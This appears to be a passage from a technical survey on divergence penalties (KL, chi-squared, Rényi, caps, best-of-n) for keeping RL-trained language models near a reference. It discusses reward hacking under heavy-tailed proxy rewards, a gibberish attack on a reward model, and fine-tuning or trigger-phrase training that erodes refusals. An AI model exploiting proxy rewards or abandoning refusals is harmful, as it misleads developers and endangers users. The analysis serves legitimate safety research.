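Suppose two models remain. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and the other gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The pessimistic imitator chooses A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, never chooses C, and asks for help 10% of the time. An ordinary mixture would give C some probability, which reinforcement learning could then increase.

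If the true policy $\tau$ is among the models kept, the pessimistic probability of every action is at most the true one. For any policy $\pi$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pess}})\ \ge\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

Any policy within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the people it imitates. This doesn't hold for imitators in general, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Any finite limit now rules out acts that the people would never take, though acts they take rarely can still become common, as with any KL limit. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

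The trained policy must also be able to ask for help. In the example, a policy that always chose for itself would add at least $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.11 nats, of KL divergence at every such step, so 100 steps would use up a budget of 10 nats.

### Obstacles to building it

The guarantee requires the true policy to be among the candidates, which is unrealistic for a model of human beings. It also requires a small enough $\alpha$, because the true policy stays among the models kept with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. If $w$ is one in a million, $\alpha$ must be $10^{-8}$ to limit the chance of failure to 1%, but nobody knows $w$ for a real person. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer but keeps more models, so the imitator asks for help more often.

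Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests become rare. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ over an infinite lifetime is at most

$$|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. The bound is finite but enormous. With two actions and the values above, it is about $5\times10^{31}$, so an agent could ask at every step of any realistic lifetime without exceeding it.

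Their simulation did far better than the bound. The imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency, choosing among about half a million models of the person who normally made the recommendations. Over 20 runs it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left. If the models start with equal weights, the formula gives a bound of about $2\times10^{50}$ here. But the candidates included a true model, and the simulation's structure was simple enough to compute exactly.

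No one has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every plausible account of how people behave. Models that share training data may all be wrong about the same act.

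Even a perfect version of the plan would limit what an AI can achieve. In a discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. People can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if they would never have tried the steps that led to it. Another reader replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour may be too. Cohen and colleagues concede much of the objection and aim for "decently-superhuman" performance rather than the best possible.

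### Later designs for agents that defer

Two of the later designs drop the KL limit but still hand control to a person in unfamiliar situations. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes an agent cautious by using the same uncertainty that makes Theorem 1 possible. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of $-L$, a large loss. After a simple unprecedented event, the Bayesian mixture must give some weight to programs that predict this loss forever. If their weight is $p$, the agent's expected reward is at most $1-(L+1)p$. When the expected reward falls to $-1$ or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

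Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, for a constant $C$, the agent never brings about the event $E$ before a mentor has done so. Over time it also performs about as well as its best mentor, while mentors act in a shrinking share of steps. But the required $L$ doubles with each bit of the event's description, so a 30-bit event needs an $L$ of more than a billion even if $C$ is zero. Their bound on the number of safety interventions is proportional to $L$. The agent also cannot be computed exactly, avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, and might build a successor without the same restraint. Suwandi shows how an approximate version could set its threshold so that it hands over whenever the ideal agent would, but this does not guarantee that it avoids the same events.

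Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, replace the Bayesian prior with an assumption that lessons carry over between situations, but less reliably the more the situations differ. Their agent asks a mentor for help when nothing in its experience is close enough. The number of requests and the agent's total shortfall against the mentor both grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are irreversible. Progress can still be very slow. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the shortfall over $T$ steps can grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For $n=10$ and a million steps, that is about 530,000, ignoring constants.

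The computable method closest to the pessimistic imitator is in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, by Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025). They assume that some $s$ of $k$ models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give that response, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. After $R$ rejections it declines to answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. With $s=1$, the numerator is the lowest probability that any model gives, as in the pessimistic imitator.

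In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The program never returned any of those pictures, and by $R=4$ it no longer declined to answer. The test was easy because the source hiding the number gave its pictures a probability of one. Long text is much harder because two harmless language models may word the same answer differently. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between the models' distributions can shrink exponentially with response length, in which case the program would almost always decline.

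## Penalties that charge more for rare outputs

A KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, so making a response a million times more likely adds only twice as much to its log ratio as making it a thousand times more likely. Chi-squared and Rényi divergence depend on the ratio itself or a power of it. Limits based on these divergences can stop a policy from collecting rare, extreme rewards with almost no divergence. They protect refusals less reliably and can block harmless changes to long responses.

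### Two stricter measures

Let $a(y)$ be the density ratio of a response $y$. The chi-squared divergence and the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$ are

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[a]-1,\qquad D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[a^{\alpha-1}\big]$$

Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as $\alpha$ falls to 1, and it never decreases as $\alpha$ rises. At $\alpha = 2$, it equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio.

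The Pareto example shows how differently these measures behave. The policies below are the same as before and make rewards above a threshold more common.

| Threshold | Mean reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 0.15 nats | 100,000 | 11.5 nats |
| 1 million | 16.5 | 0.0003 nats | 100 million | 18.4 nats |
| 1 trillion | 1.5 million | 0.00007 nats | $10^{24}$ | 55.3 nats |

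The first policy makes extreme responses 10 million times more likely and produces them 1% of the time. Its chi-squared divergence is roughly the product of these two numbers. The second policy produces extreme responses a thousand times less often than the first, but its density ratio on them is a million times larger, so its chi-squared divergence is higher even though its KL divergence is lower.

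### A bound that needs only finite variance

Let $m$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the reference. Since $a$ averages 1 under the reference, the gain in mean reward is the reference average of $(a-1)(U-m)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-m\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(a-1)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(U-m)^2]}=\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

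This holds for any reward with finite variance, heavy-tailed or not. The Pareto reward has a standard deviation of 0.87, so raising its mean from 1.5 to 16.5 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, whichever responses the policy uses. If utility has finite variance, the same inequality means that a chi-squared limit also restricts how far average utility can fall, even through rare, very harmful outcomes.

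A chi-squared penalty has a finite optimum too. The gain minus $\beta\chi^2$ can never exceed $\sigma^2/4\beta$. If $\beta$ is large enough, the best policy sets $a=1+(U-m)/2\beta$, which changes average utility by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(U,V)}{2\beta}$$

So utility improves whenever it is positively correlated with the proxy under the reference. In the earlier case of Gaussian utility with an independent Pareto error, setting $\beta=5$ raises the proxy reward by 0.175, including a 0.1 rise in utility. With a KL penalty, this problem has no finite optimum at any coefficient. The formula for $a$ would give a negative probability to any response scoring more than $2\beta$ below average, so for smaller $\beta$ the best policy gives the worst responses zero probability and the covariance result no longer holds exactly.

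A chi-squared penalty fails when the reward's variance is infinite. If the chance of a reward above $x$ falls as $x^{-1.5}$, a policy can reach any mean reward with arbitrarily little chi-squared divergence. A limit on Rényi divergence of order above 3 still works in this case, because higher orders need fewer finite moments.

### What the stricter measures do for a refusal

The model in the earlier example complies with a dangerous request one time in a million. The table gives the highest compliance rate that each kind of limit allows on that prompt.

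| Limit | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Largest log density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.010% | 1.01 in a million |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.033% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.13% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 nats | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |

The stricter measures help a lot when the limit on divergence is small, but their advantage disappears as the limit grows. If the model always complies, every complying response becomes a million times as likely as before, so the Rényi divergence of every order is 13.8 nats, the same as the KL divergence.

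A chi-squared penalty is far more restrictive than a Rényi penalty because it doesn't take the logarithm. A policy that is certain to comply has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a chi-squared penalty in a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and treats $\beta\ln a$ as the reward that the policy implies. The variant uses $\beta(a+\ln a)$ instead, which corresponds to penalizing the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy's density ratios cannot exceed roughly $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under a KL penalty alone.

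Suppose complying earns a reward 1 higher than refusing. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy under this mixed penalty complies 18 times in a million, whereas the optimal policy under KL complies 99.8% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 raises the rate under the mixed penalty to only 0.1%, but at that setting the policy would solve a problem 99% of the time if the reference solves it once in 1,000 attempts. The penalty therefore allows moderately rare successes to become common but keeps much rarer behaviour rare.

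Huang and colleagues show the benefit in a case with four responses and $n$ preference comparisons. A familiar response has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses, one excellent and one worthless, each have a probability of $1/(2n)$. The comparisons often include neither, so the learned reward may be wrong about which is which. If it is, with $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.032$, the KL-penalized policy would choose the worthless response more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% under the mixed penalty. Their general guarantee assumes a bounded true reward, so it addresses gaps in the data rather than extreme rewards.

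A Rényi penalty is weaker in principle because it leaves the objective unbounded when the reward is heavy-tailed. A policy that always earns more than $t$ has a Rényi divergence of $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$, which for such a reward grows more slowly than $t$. The penalty may still work in practice, because it creates a dip in the objective that training would have to cross. In the refusal example, with $\beta=0.05$ and order 2, full compliance is the best policy, since it gains 1 unit of reward and incurs a penalty of only 0.69. But the objective first peaks at a compliance rate of 11 in a million, then falls until the rate reaches 10%, and does not return to its starting value until about 65%. Training that takes small steps from the reference would probably stop at the first peak.

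Long responses are the main obstacle to using chi-squared. Since $\chi^2\ge e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}-1$, a harmless change of style that adds 0.01 nats of KL at each of 1,000 tokens has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. Even at $\beta=0.001$, the mixed penalty would subtract 11 units of reward. Summing chi-squared over tokens avoids this but protects much less against changes in decisions that are spread over several tokens. If compliance requires ten tokens that each have a probability of one quarter, the reference complies about once in a million times. Making all ten certain gives a per-token sum of only 30, while the chi-squared divergence of the whole response is about a million.

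### What theory guarantees under a Rényi limit

In their work on heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a Rényi limit (Lemma 5.1). Unless the limit is loose enough to put all probability on the highest-scoring responses, the policy drops every response that scores below some threshold $t$ and reweights the others:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\ \propto\ \big(U(x,y)-t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

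The weight grows in proportion to $U-t$ at order 2 and to $\sqrt{U-t}$ at order 3. Under KL it would grow exponentially.

For the Pareto reward with an order-2 limit of 1.39 nats, the threshold is 1 and the density ratio is $2(U-1)$. The mean reward doubles from 1.5 to 3. Rewards above 1,000 become about 3,000 times likelier, but they still occur only three times in a million and add 0.006 to the mean. A KL limit of the same size would allow an arbitrarily large mean.

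The exception in the lemma covers pass-or-fail rewards. If the highest-scoring responses have a total reference probability of $p$, the policy can produce only those responses and stay within any limit of at least $\ln(1/p)$ nats.

Theorem 5.2 bounds the gain in reward for sub-Weibull tails, those for which the chance of a deviation above $x$ is at most $2e^{-(x/C)^\theta}$ for some scale $C$ and exponent $\theta$. The gain is then at most

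$$C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+c_{\alpha,\theta}\big]^{1/\theta}+2\Big)$$

where $c_{\alpha,\theta}$ is a constant. This rules out unlimited reward within a fixed Rényi limit, even for $\theta<1$, where tails are heavy. But the bound is loose for small changes. With $\theta=0.5$ and order 2, it allows a gain of about $335\,C$ even when the policy has not changed at all. The variance bound goes to zero in that case. At large divergences the order reverses, since the variance bound grows as $e^{D_2/2}$ and the theorem's bound only as a power of the divergence.

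The theorem also excludes power-law tails, the kind that best fits financial returns. A Pareto tail falls more slowly than $e^{-(x/C)^\theta}$ for every positive $\theta$, so no choice of $C$ makes it sub-Weibull. The variance bound still covers power-law tails when the variance is finite.

### Testing Rényi penalties on language models

For their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on chat data, then trained it with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A half-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences supplied the proxy reward. A stronger Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied a "gold" score, which they used only for evaluation. They made the proxy heavy-tailed by replacing each rescaled score $r$ with

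$$\mathrm{sign}(r)\,|r|^{\kappa},\qquad \kappa\in\{1,6,8,10\}$$

With $\kappa=8$, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses stays the same.

With a KL penalty and $\kappa$ above 1, the proxy score generally kept rising as the policy diverged, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and then levelled off. As a check, the researchers added heavy-tailed random noise to the reward instead, and training with orders 2 to 10 was again stable. They list no KL run for this check, so it does not show that KL would have done worse.

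The second experiment used Rényi penalties in the gibberish attack that a KL penalty had failed to stop. The attacking policy was Qwen3-1.7B, the target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the gold score came from an older OpenAssistant reward model. With orders 2 and 4, the gold score tended to rise with the target score and then level off instead of falling. The upper tail of the target score was also lighter than under KL, especially at order 4.

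Both experiments used $\beta=1$ for every order, which biases the comparison against KL. Rényi divergence is never below KL divergence, and for small changes it is roughly $\alpha$ times as large. The order-10 runs therefore had a penalty up to about ten times as strong near the reference. A stronger KL penalty might have stopped training before the gold score fell, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A fair test would tune $\beta$ separately for each order, or compare gold scores at the same proxy score, within the range all runs reach.

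The experiments also match the theory only loosely. Theorem 5.2 concerns a fixed limit, whereas the experiments used a penalty. In the first experiment, GRPO compared only four responses at a time. If the code applied the usual normalization, no response could have a normalized reward above about 1.7, however extreme its original score. The divergence is also harder to estimate at higher orders, because a tenth-order estimate depends on the ninth power of each density ratio. Even at order 2, if compliance has risen from one in a million to 1%, the true divergence is 4.6 nats, but a sample containing only refusals gives an estimate of about −0.01.

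A second reward model helps detect exploits that depend on errors specific to the first. If the second model's score, the gold score, falls while the proxy score rises, something has probably gone wrong. A rising gold score is weaker evidence of quality, because both models can reward length, confident wording or gibberish. In the second experiment, neither model received the prompt, so their scores could not show whether a response answered it. Testing that would require human judgements or tasks with checkable answers.

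### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply chi-squared to a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Their bound uses the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward under the reference. Measure each reward in its own standard deviations from its reference mean. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that has unit variance and no correlation with the true reward. By the variance bound, the remainder's average can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

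$$\Delta V\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta U-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ are the changes in the scaled rewards. If the right-hand side is positive, true reward must have improved. The developer has to know $r$ to choose the penalty strength this way, but not the true reward of each new response.

Measuring visited states matters because many small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time chose actions close to the reference's, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each method. Higher is better. The last two columns show the better of two versions, one measuring states alone and the other measuring states with actions.

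| Task | Reference | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

In the pandemic and glucose tasks, nearly all the improvement came from measuring visits, and KL did about as well as chi-squared. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato task, a small grid world.

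For a chatbot that writes one response, the two kinds of measurement are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this case with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, which was 0.27, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer chi-squared once both coefficients are tuned. The researchers also chose the coefficients using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

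Measuring how often a policy visits each state could matter more for agents. After the first few empty replies, the silent teacher stayed close to its reference token by token, but it spent most of the episode in conversations the reference would rarely reach. If the reference reaches them one time in 22,000, a policy that is always there has a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000. The method can therefore address both extreme rewards and decisions that add little KL but have lasting effects, if the density ratio is estimated accurately. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, which may learn little about very rare states.

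### Caps on the density ratio and best-of-n

A cap on the density ratio is the strictest of these limits. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a simple version called the quantilizer, which draws at random from the top fraction of reference responses as ranked by the proxy. If that fraction is 1%, no response becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference. The expected amount of any non-negative harm therefore grows at most a hundredfold, even if the harm is heavy-tailed and the proxy is completely wrong about it. The one-in-a-million compliance rate can rise to at most one in 10,000, and the mean of the Pareto reward rises from 1.5 to 7.0.

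A cap addresses both problems, but it also limits improvement. Under a 100-fold cap, a correct solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts could rise to at most 1% of attempts. A cap is also difficult to apply to long texts, because making each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely makes the whole text about 21,000 times more likely.

Best-of-$n$ sampling limits how likely a rare response can become, because it can return only one of its $n$ draws. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance that a response with probability $p$ appears among the draws as $1-(1-p)^n$, which is at most $np$. With $n=16$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the probability of compliance therefore stays below 16 in a million. The KL divergence of best-of-16 is at most 1.84 nats, but a trained policy with that much divergence could comply 16.5% of the time.

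Best-of-$n$ also limits the reward gained from a heavy tail. For the Pareto reward, the mean reward is 3.4 at $n=16$ and 13.5 at $n=1{,}000$. In Theorem 5.3, Zhang and colleagues show that for sub-Weibull rewards the gain grows no faster than about $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$, and that the Rényi divergence never exceeds $\ln n$. Limiting the proxy reward does not protect utility, which still fell at large $n$ in Kwa and colleagues' simulation.

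The cap also limits safety improvements. Yuan and colleagues applied best-of-$n$ to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with no safety training and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The share of harmful responses fell from 66% to 49% with $n=8$ and to 44% with $n=32$. Doubling $n$ to 64 raised the average reward again but left the share of harmful responses at 44%.

*Best-of-Tails* adjusts the selection rule for each prompt according to how many responses score near the maximum. The rule moves between exponential weights, which correspond to a KL penalty, and linear weights, which correspond to a chi-squared penalty. This method did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. The results show that adapting to reward error helps, but they do not test protection against unlimited rewards because the scores were bounded.

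### Bounded rewards

Clipping the reward is the simplest way to remove a heavy tail. If the reward's range has width $w$, a policy with a KL divergence of $B$ nats can gain at most $w\sqrt{B/2}$. With a width of 1 and a divergence of 0.0003 nats, the gain is at most 0.012, so the policies in the Pareto example lose their advantage.

Clipping doesn't make a decision harder to change, since even a pass-or-fail reward can favour switching from refusing to complying. Behaviour can also change a lot under a fairly tight clip. If the Pareto reward is clipped at 10, the reference policy reaches the maximum 0.1% of the time, but the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ reaches it 56% of the time.

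All responses above the upper clip get the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps their relative odds from the reference. This helps if the highest scores are errors, because an exploit that the reference almost never produces stays rare among the top responses. But if they are accurate, clipping removes the incentive to turn a good response into an excellent one. Clipping low scores can remove the difference between a loss and a disaster, as in the trading example. Clipping only high scores would avoid this but leave any errors at the bottom in place.

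### Heavier penalties on chosen tokens

Another approach keeps the KL penalty but gives some tokens more weight. Suppose the coefficient is 0.1 for the first five tokens and 0.001 after that. The penalty then outweighs a reward gain of 1 from switching the opening words from refusal to guaranteed compliance, but subtracts 0.05 for a style change of 50 nats spread over the rest of the response. This addresses decisions that add little KL, but not heavy-tailed rewards, because Theorem 1 shows that a KL penalty fails against them at any coefficient.

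Qi and colleagues tested a related idea in supervised fine-tuning. Their objective multiplies the usual gradient at token position $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+a_t^{\beta_t}}$$

where $a_t$ is the token's density ratio against the original safe model. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the fine-tuned model makes the token likelier. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. A token that has become ten times likelier keeps 2% of its gradient when $\beta_t=2$ and 89% when $\beta_t=0.1$.

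After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time with the standard objective and 4.6% with the constrained one. For Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. The constrained objective was less effective when the examples taught Llama to comply only after a trigger phrase, reducing the harmful rate from 90.9% to 10.9%. Fine-tuning Llama on the harmless task of summarizing conversations raised its harmful rate from 1.5% to 23.4% with the standard objective but only to 3.2% with the constrained one, and the summaries were nearly as good. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was lower with the constrained objective, at 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

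Choosing tokens by position works when refusals begin in the first few words. It would miss cases where a model opens with a refusal and then complies, or where a reasoning model refuses or complies only after several paragraphs. It would also miss most of the changes in mathematical reasoning.

Other methods choose tokens by their content or by the model's confidence. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) picked 50 tokens from the vocabulary by comparing a model with a copy altered to refuse everything, then trained the model towards the altered copy on those tokens only. The average rate of successful attacks fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B. General ability barely changed in either model. The loss is a flawed measure of distance because it adds up only part of the KL sum. This partial sum can be negative, and it is lowest when each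 chosen token has 37% of its probability under the altered copy, rather than the same probability. Treating all the other tokens as a single outcome would fix this.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, keep the KL penalty on stretches of text where the model is unusually confident and drop it elsewhere once an answer runs too long. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, this cut the average answer from 6,132 tokens to 1,886 and lowered accuracy only from 62.4% to 61.0%. The same rule could harm safety, because a model that is just beginning to comply gives the first complying token a low probability, and the rule could remove the penalty from the token where it matters most.

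A developer can test more directly whether a token is decisive by sampling many continuations before and after it and measuring how much the chance of compliance changes. With 20 continuations at each of 1,000 positions, this takes 20,000 extra responses for every response examined. The developer could instead penalize a change in the refusal rate, using the two-outcome formula and a classifier that recognizes refusals. This would work wherever the decision falls in the response, but it needs enough samples to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs, and it protects only the behaviours the developer thought to list.

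## Whether safety behaviour survives capability training under a KL penalty

Developers who train a model on mathematics or code usually want it to keep refusing harmful requests, although the reward doesn't measure refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence that it can, finding that RLVR with a KL penalty left models about as safe as before on average, while supervised fine-tuning made them far more harmful. The paper also proves that ideal training doesn't change safety if safety is unrelated to success at the task. Neither result shows that the KL penalty is what protects safety.

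### Harmful answers before and after training

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models, five trained on mathematics and one on code, with the models they started from. All six belonged to the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 or 32 billion parameters. The researchers made the same comparison for OpenThinker and s1.1, two 32-billion-parameter models trained to reason by imitating worked solutions.

Each model answered prompts from five test sets. I-BeaverTails had 1,000 harmful prompts of many kinds, I-CoNa had 178 requests for hate speech, and I-Controversial had 40 prompts on divisive topics such as immigration. I-PhysicalSafety had 100 prompts about physical dangers, and Q-Harm had a mix of 100 harmful questions. One classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not, and another scored its harm from 0 to 4.

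Across the six RLVR models, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points, and the harm score barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate by 24.8 points and the score by 0.83. The table gives the rates for each model, with each test set weighted by its number of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
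| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

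The average improvement under RLVR comes entirely from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before training. The other four became slightly more harmful. Most of those increases are small enough to be sampling error, but the 32-billion-parameter model's increase is not. On I-BeaverTails, its harmful rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, and its average harm score rose from 1.09 to 1.35. The instruction-tuned models matter most for this question because they had learned to refuse harmful prompts before RLVR.

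RLVR still increased harmful answers much less than supervised fine-tuning did. From the same 32-billion-parameter starting model, RLVR raised the rate of harmful answers by 4 points, and supervised fine-tuning raised it by 15 or 34.

### Task, data or penalty

These experiments do not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because Cho and colleagues ran no comparison with a coefficient of zero. They used a coefficient of 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. The larger model had the largest rise in harmful answers, but it differed from the others in both size and coefficient.

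Penalties this weak may hardly affect training. *AGPO* (2026), which describes another algorithm for RLVR, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% on a standard mathematics test when trained with KL coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 respectively. The three runs might still have differed in safety, which the paper did not test.

The supervised models also differ from the RLVR models in more than the training method. OpenThinker learned from 114,000 worked examples and s1.1 from a separate curated set, whereas the RLVR models trained on their own solutions to mathematics problems. The supervised models also improved far more. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the starting model scored 13.3%, the RLVR model 16.7%, s1.1 53.3% and OpenThinker 60.0%. The RLVR model solved only one more problem than the starting model, so it had learned little and had little opportunity to lose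 its refusals. A fairer test would compare the methods after equal gains in mathematics.

Training a model on its own samples may preserve its safety behaviour even without a KL penalty, perhaps because fewer weights change. Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model left 0.6% of its stored weights unchanged. Starting from the same model, DAPO, which trains on the model's own samples without a KL penalty, left 79.7% unchanged. Part of this difference comes from rounding, since low-precision storage discards very small updates, and raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity in weight changes. A small change in weights can also produce a large change in one behaviour.

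### When ideal training leaves safety alone

The theory in Cho and colleagues assumes that each response follows one of a finite number of paths. A path $r$ has a fixed chance $g(r)$ of succeeding at the task and a fixed chance $s(r)$ of being safe. The optimal policy multiplies each path's reference probability by $e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales. The change in the safety rate on a prompt is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(s,\;e^{g/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big]}$$

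The published theorem states the right-hand side as an upper bound on the size of the change, but its proof establishes equality. If safety and success are independent under the reference policy, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same at every $\beta$. If no response to a prompt can earn reward, $g$ is zero everywhere and the optimal policy on that prompt is the reference policy.

The formula applies only to prompts in the training data, where the objective contains both a reward and a penalty. It does not cover harmful requests to a model trained on mathematics, because the data set contains no such requests. The objective therefore has no term for them, and a policy can be optimal whatever it does on them. The model's behaviour on these requests depends on how training on some prompts changes a network's behaviour on others.

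Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this effect in a very small transformer, with about 100,000 parameters. They trained it on 64 multiplication problems, a setup that let them compute the probability of every possible answer exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Under the ideal formula, wrong answers would make up the same share of accepted answers as in the reference model, about 12.8%.

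After actual training, the share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share averaged 16.0%, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. A larger learning rate raised it by an average of 60 percentage points. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on other problems too, and rejecting it makes it less likely. This effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters.

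Mathematics training could weaken refusals in a similar way. An answer to a mathematics problem can earn reward and a refusal cannot, so training favours answering on every prompt. Whether this preference carries over to harmful requests depends on how much the network's computations for the two kinds of prompt overlap. An ordinary KL penalty would not register a change in how the model responds to harmful requests, because it measures divergence only on the mathematics prompts.

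### Tasks where unsafe behaviour earns reward

Independence fails when the task rewards unsafe behaviour. If a coding prompt asks for malware, working code gets a reward of 1 and a refusal gets 0, so the model can succeed only by being unsafe. For a reference model that complies one time in a million, the covariance formula at $\beta=0.05$ gives a rise to 99.8% compliance, matching the earlier calculation. A developer who tested for independence with 10,000 samples would most likely see only refusals, all with a reward of 0, and so could not detect the dependence.

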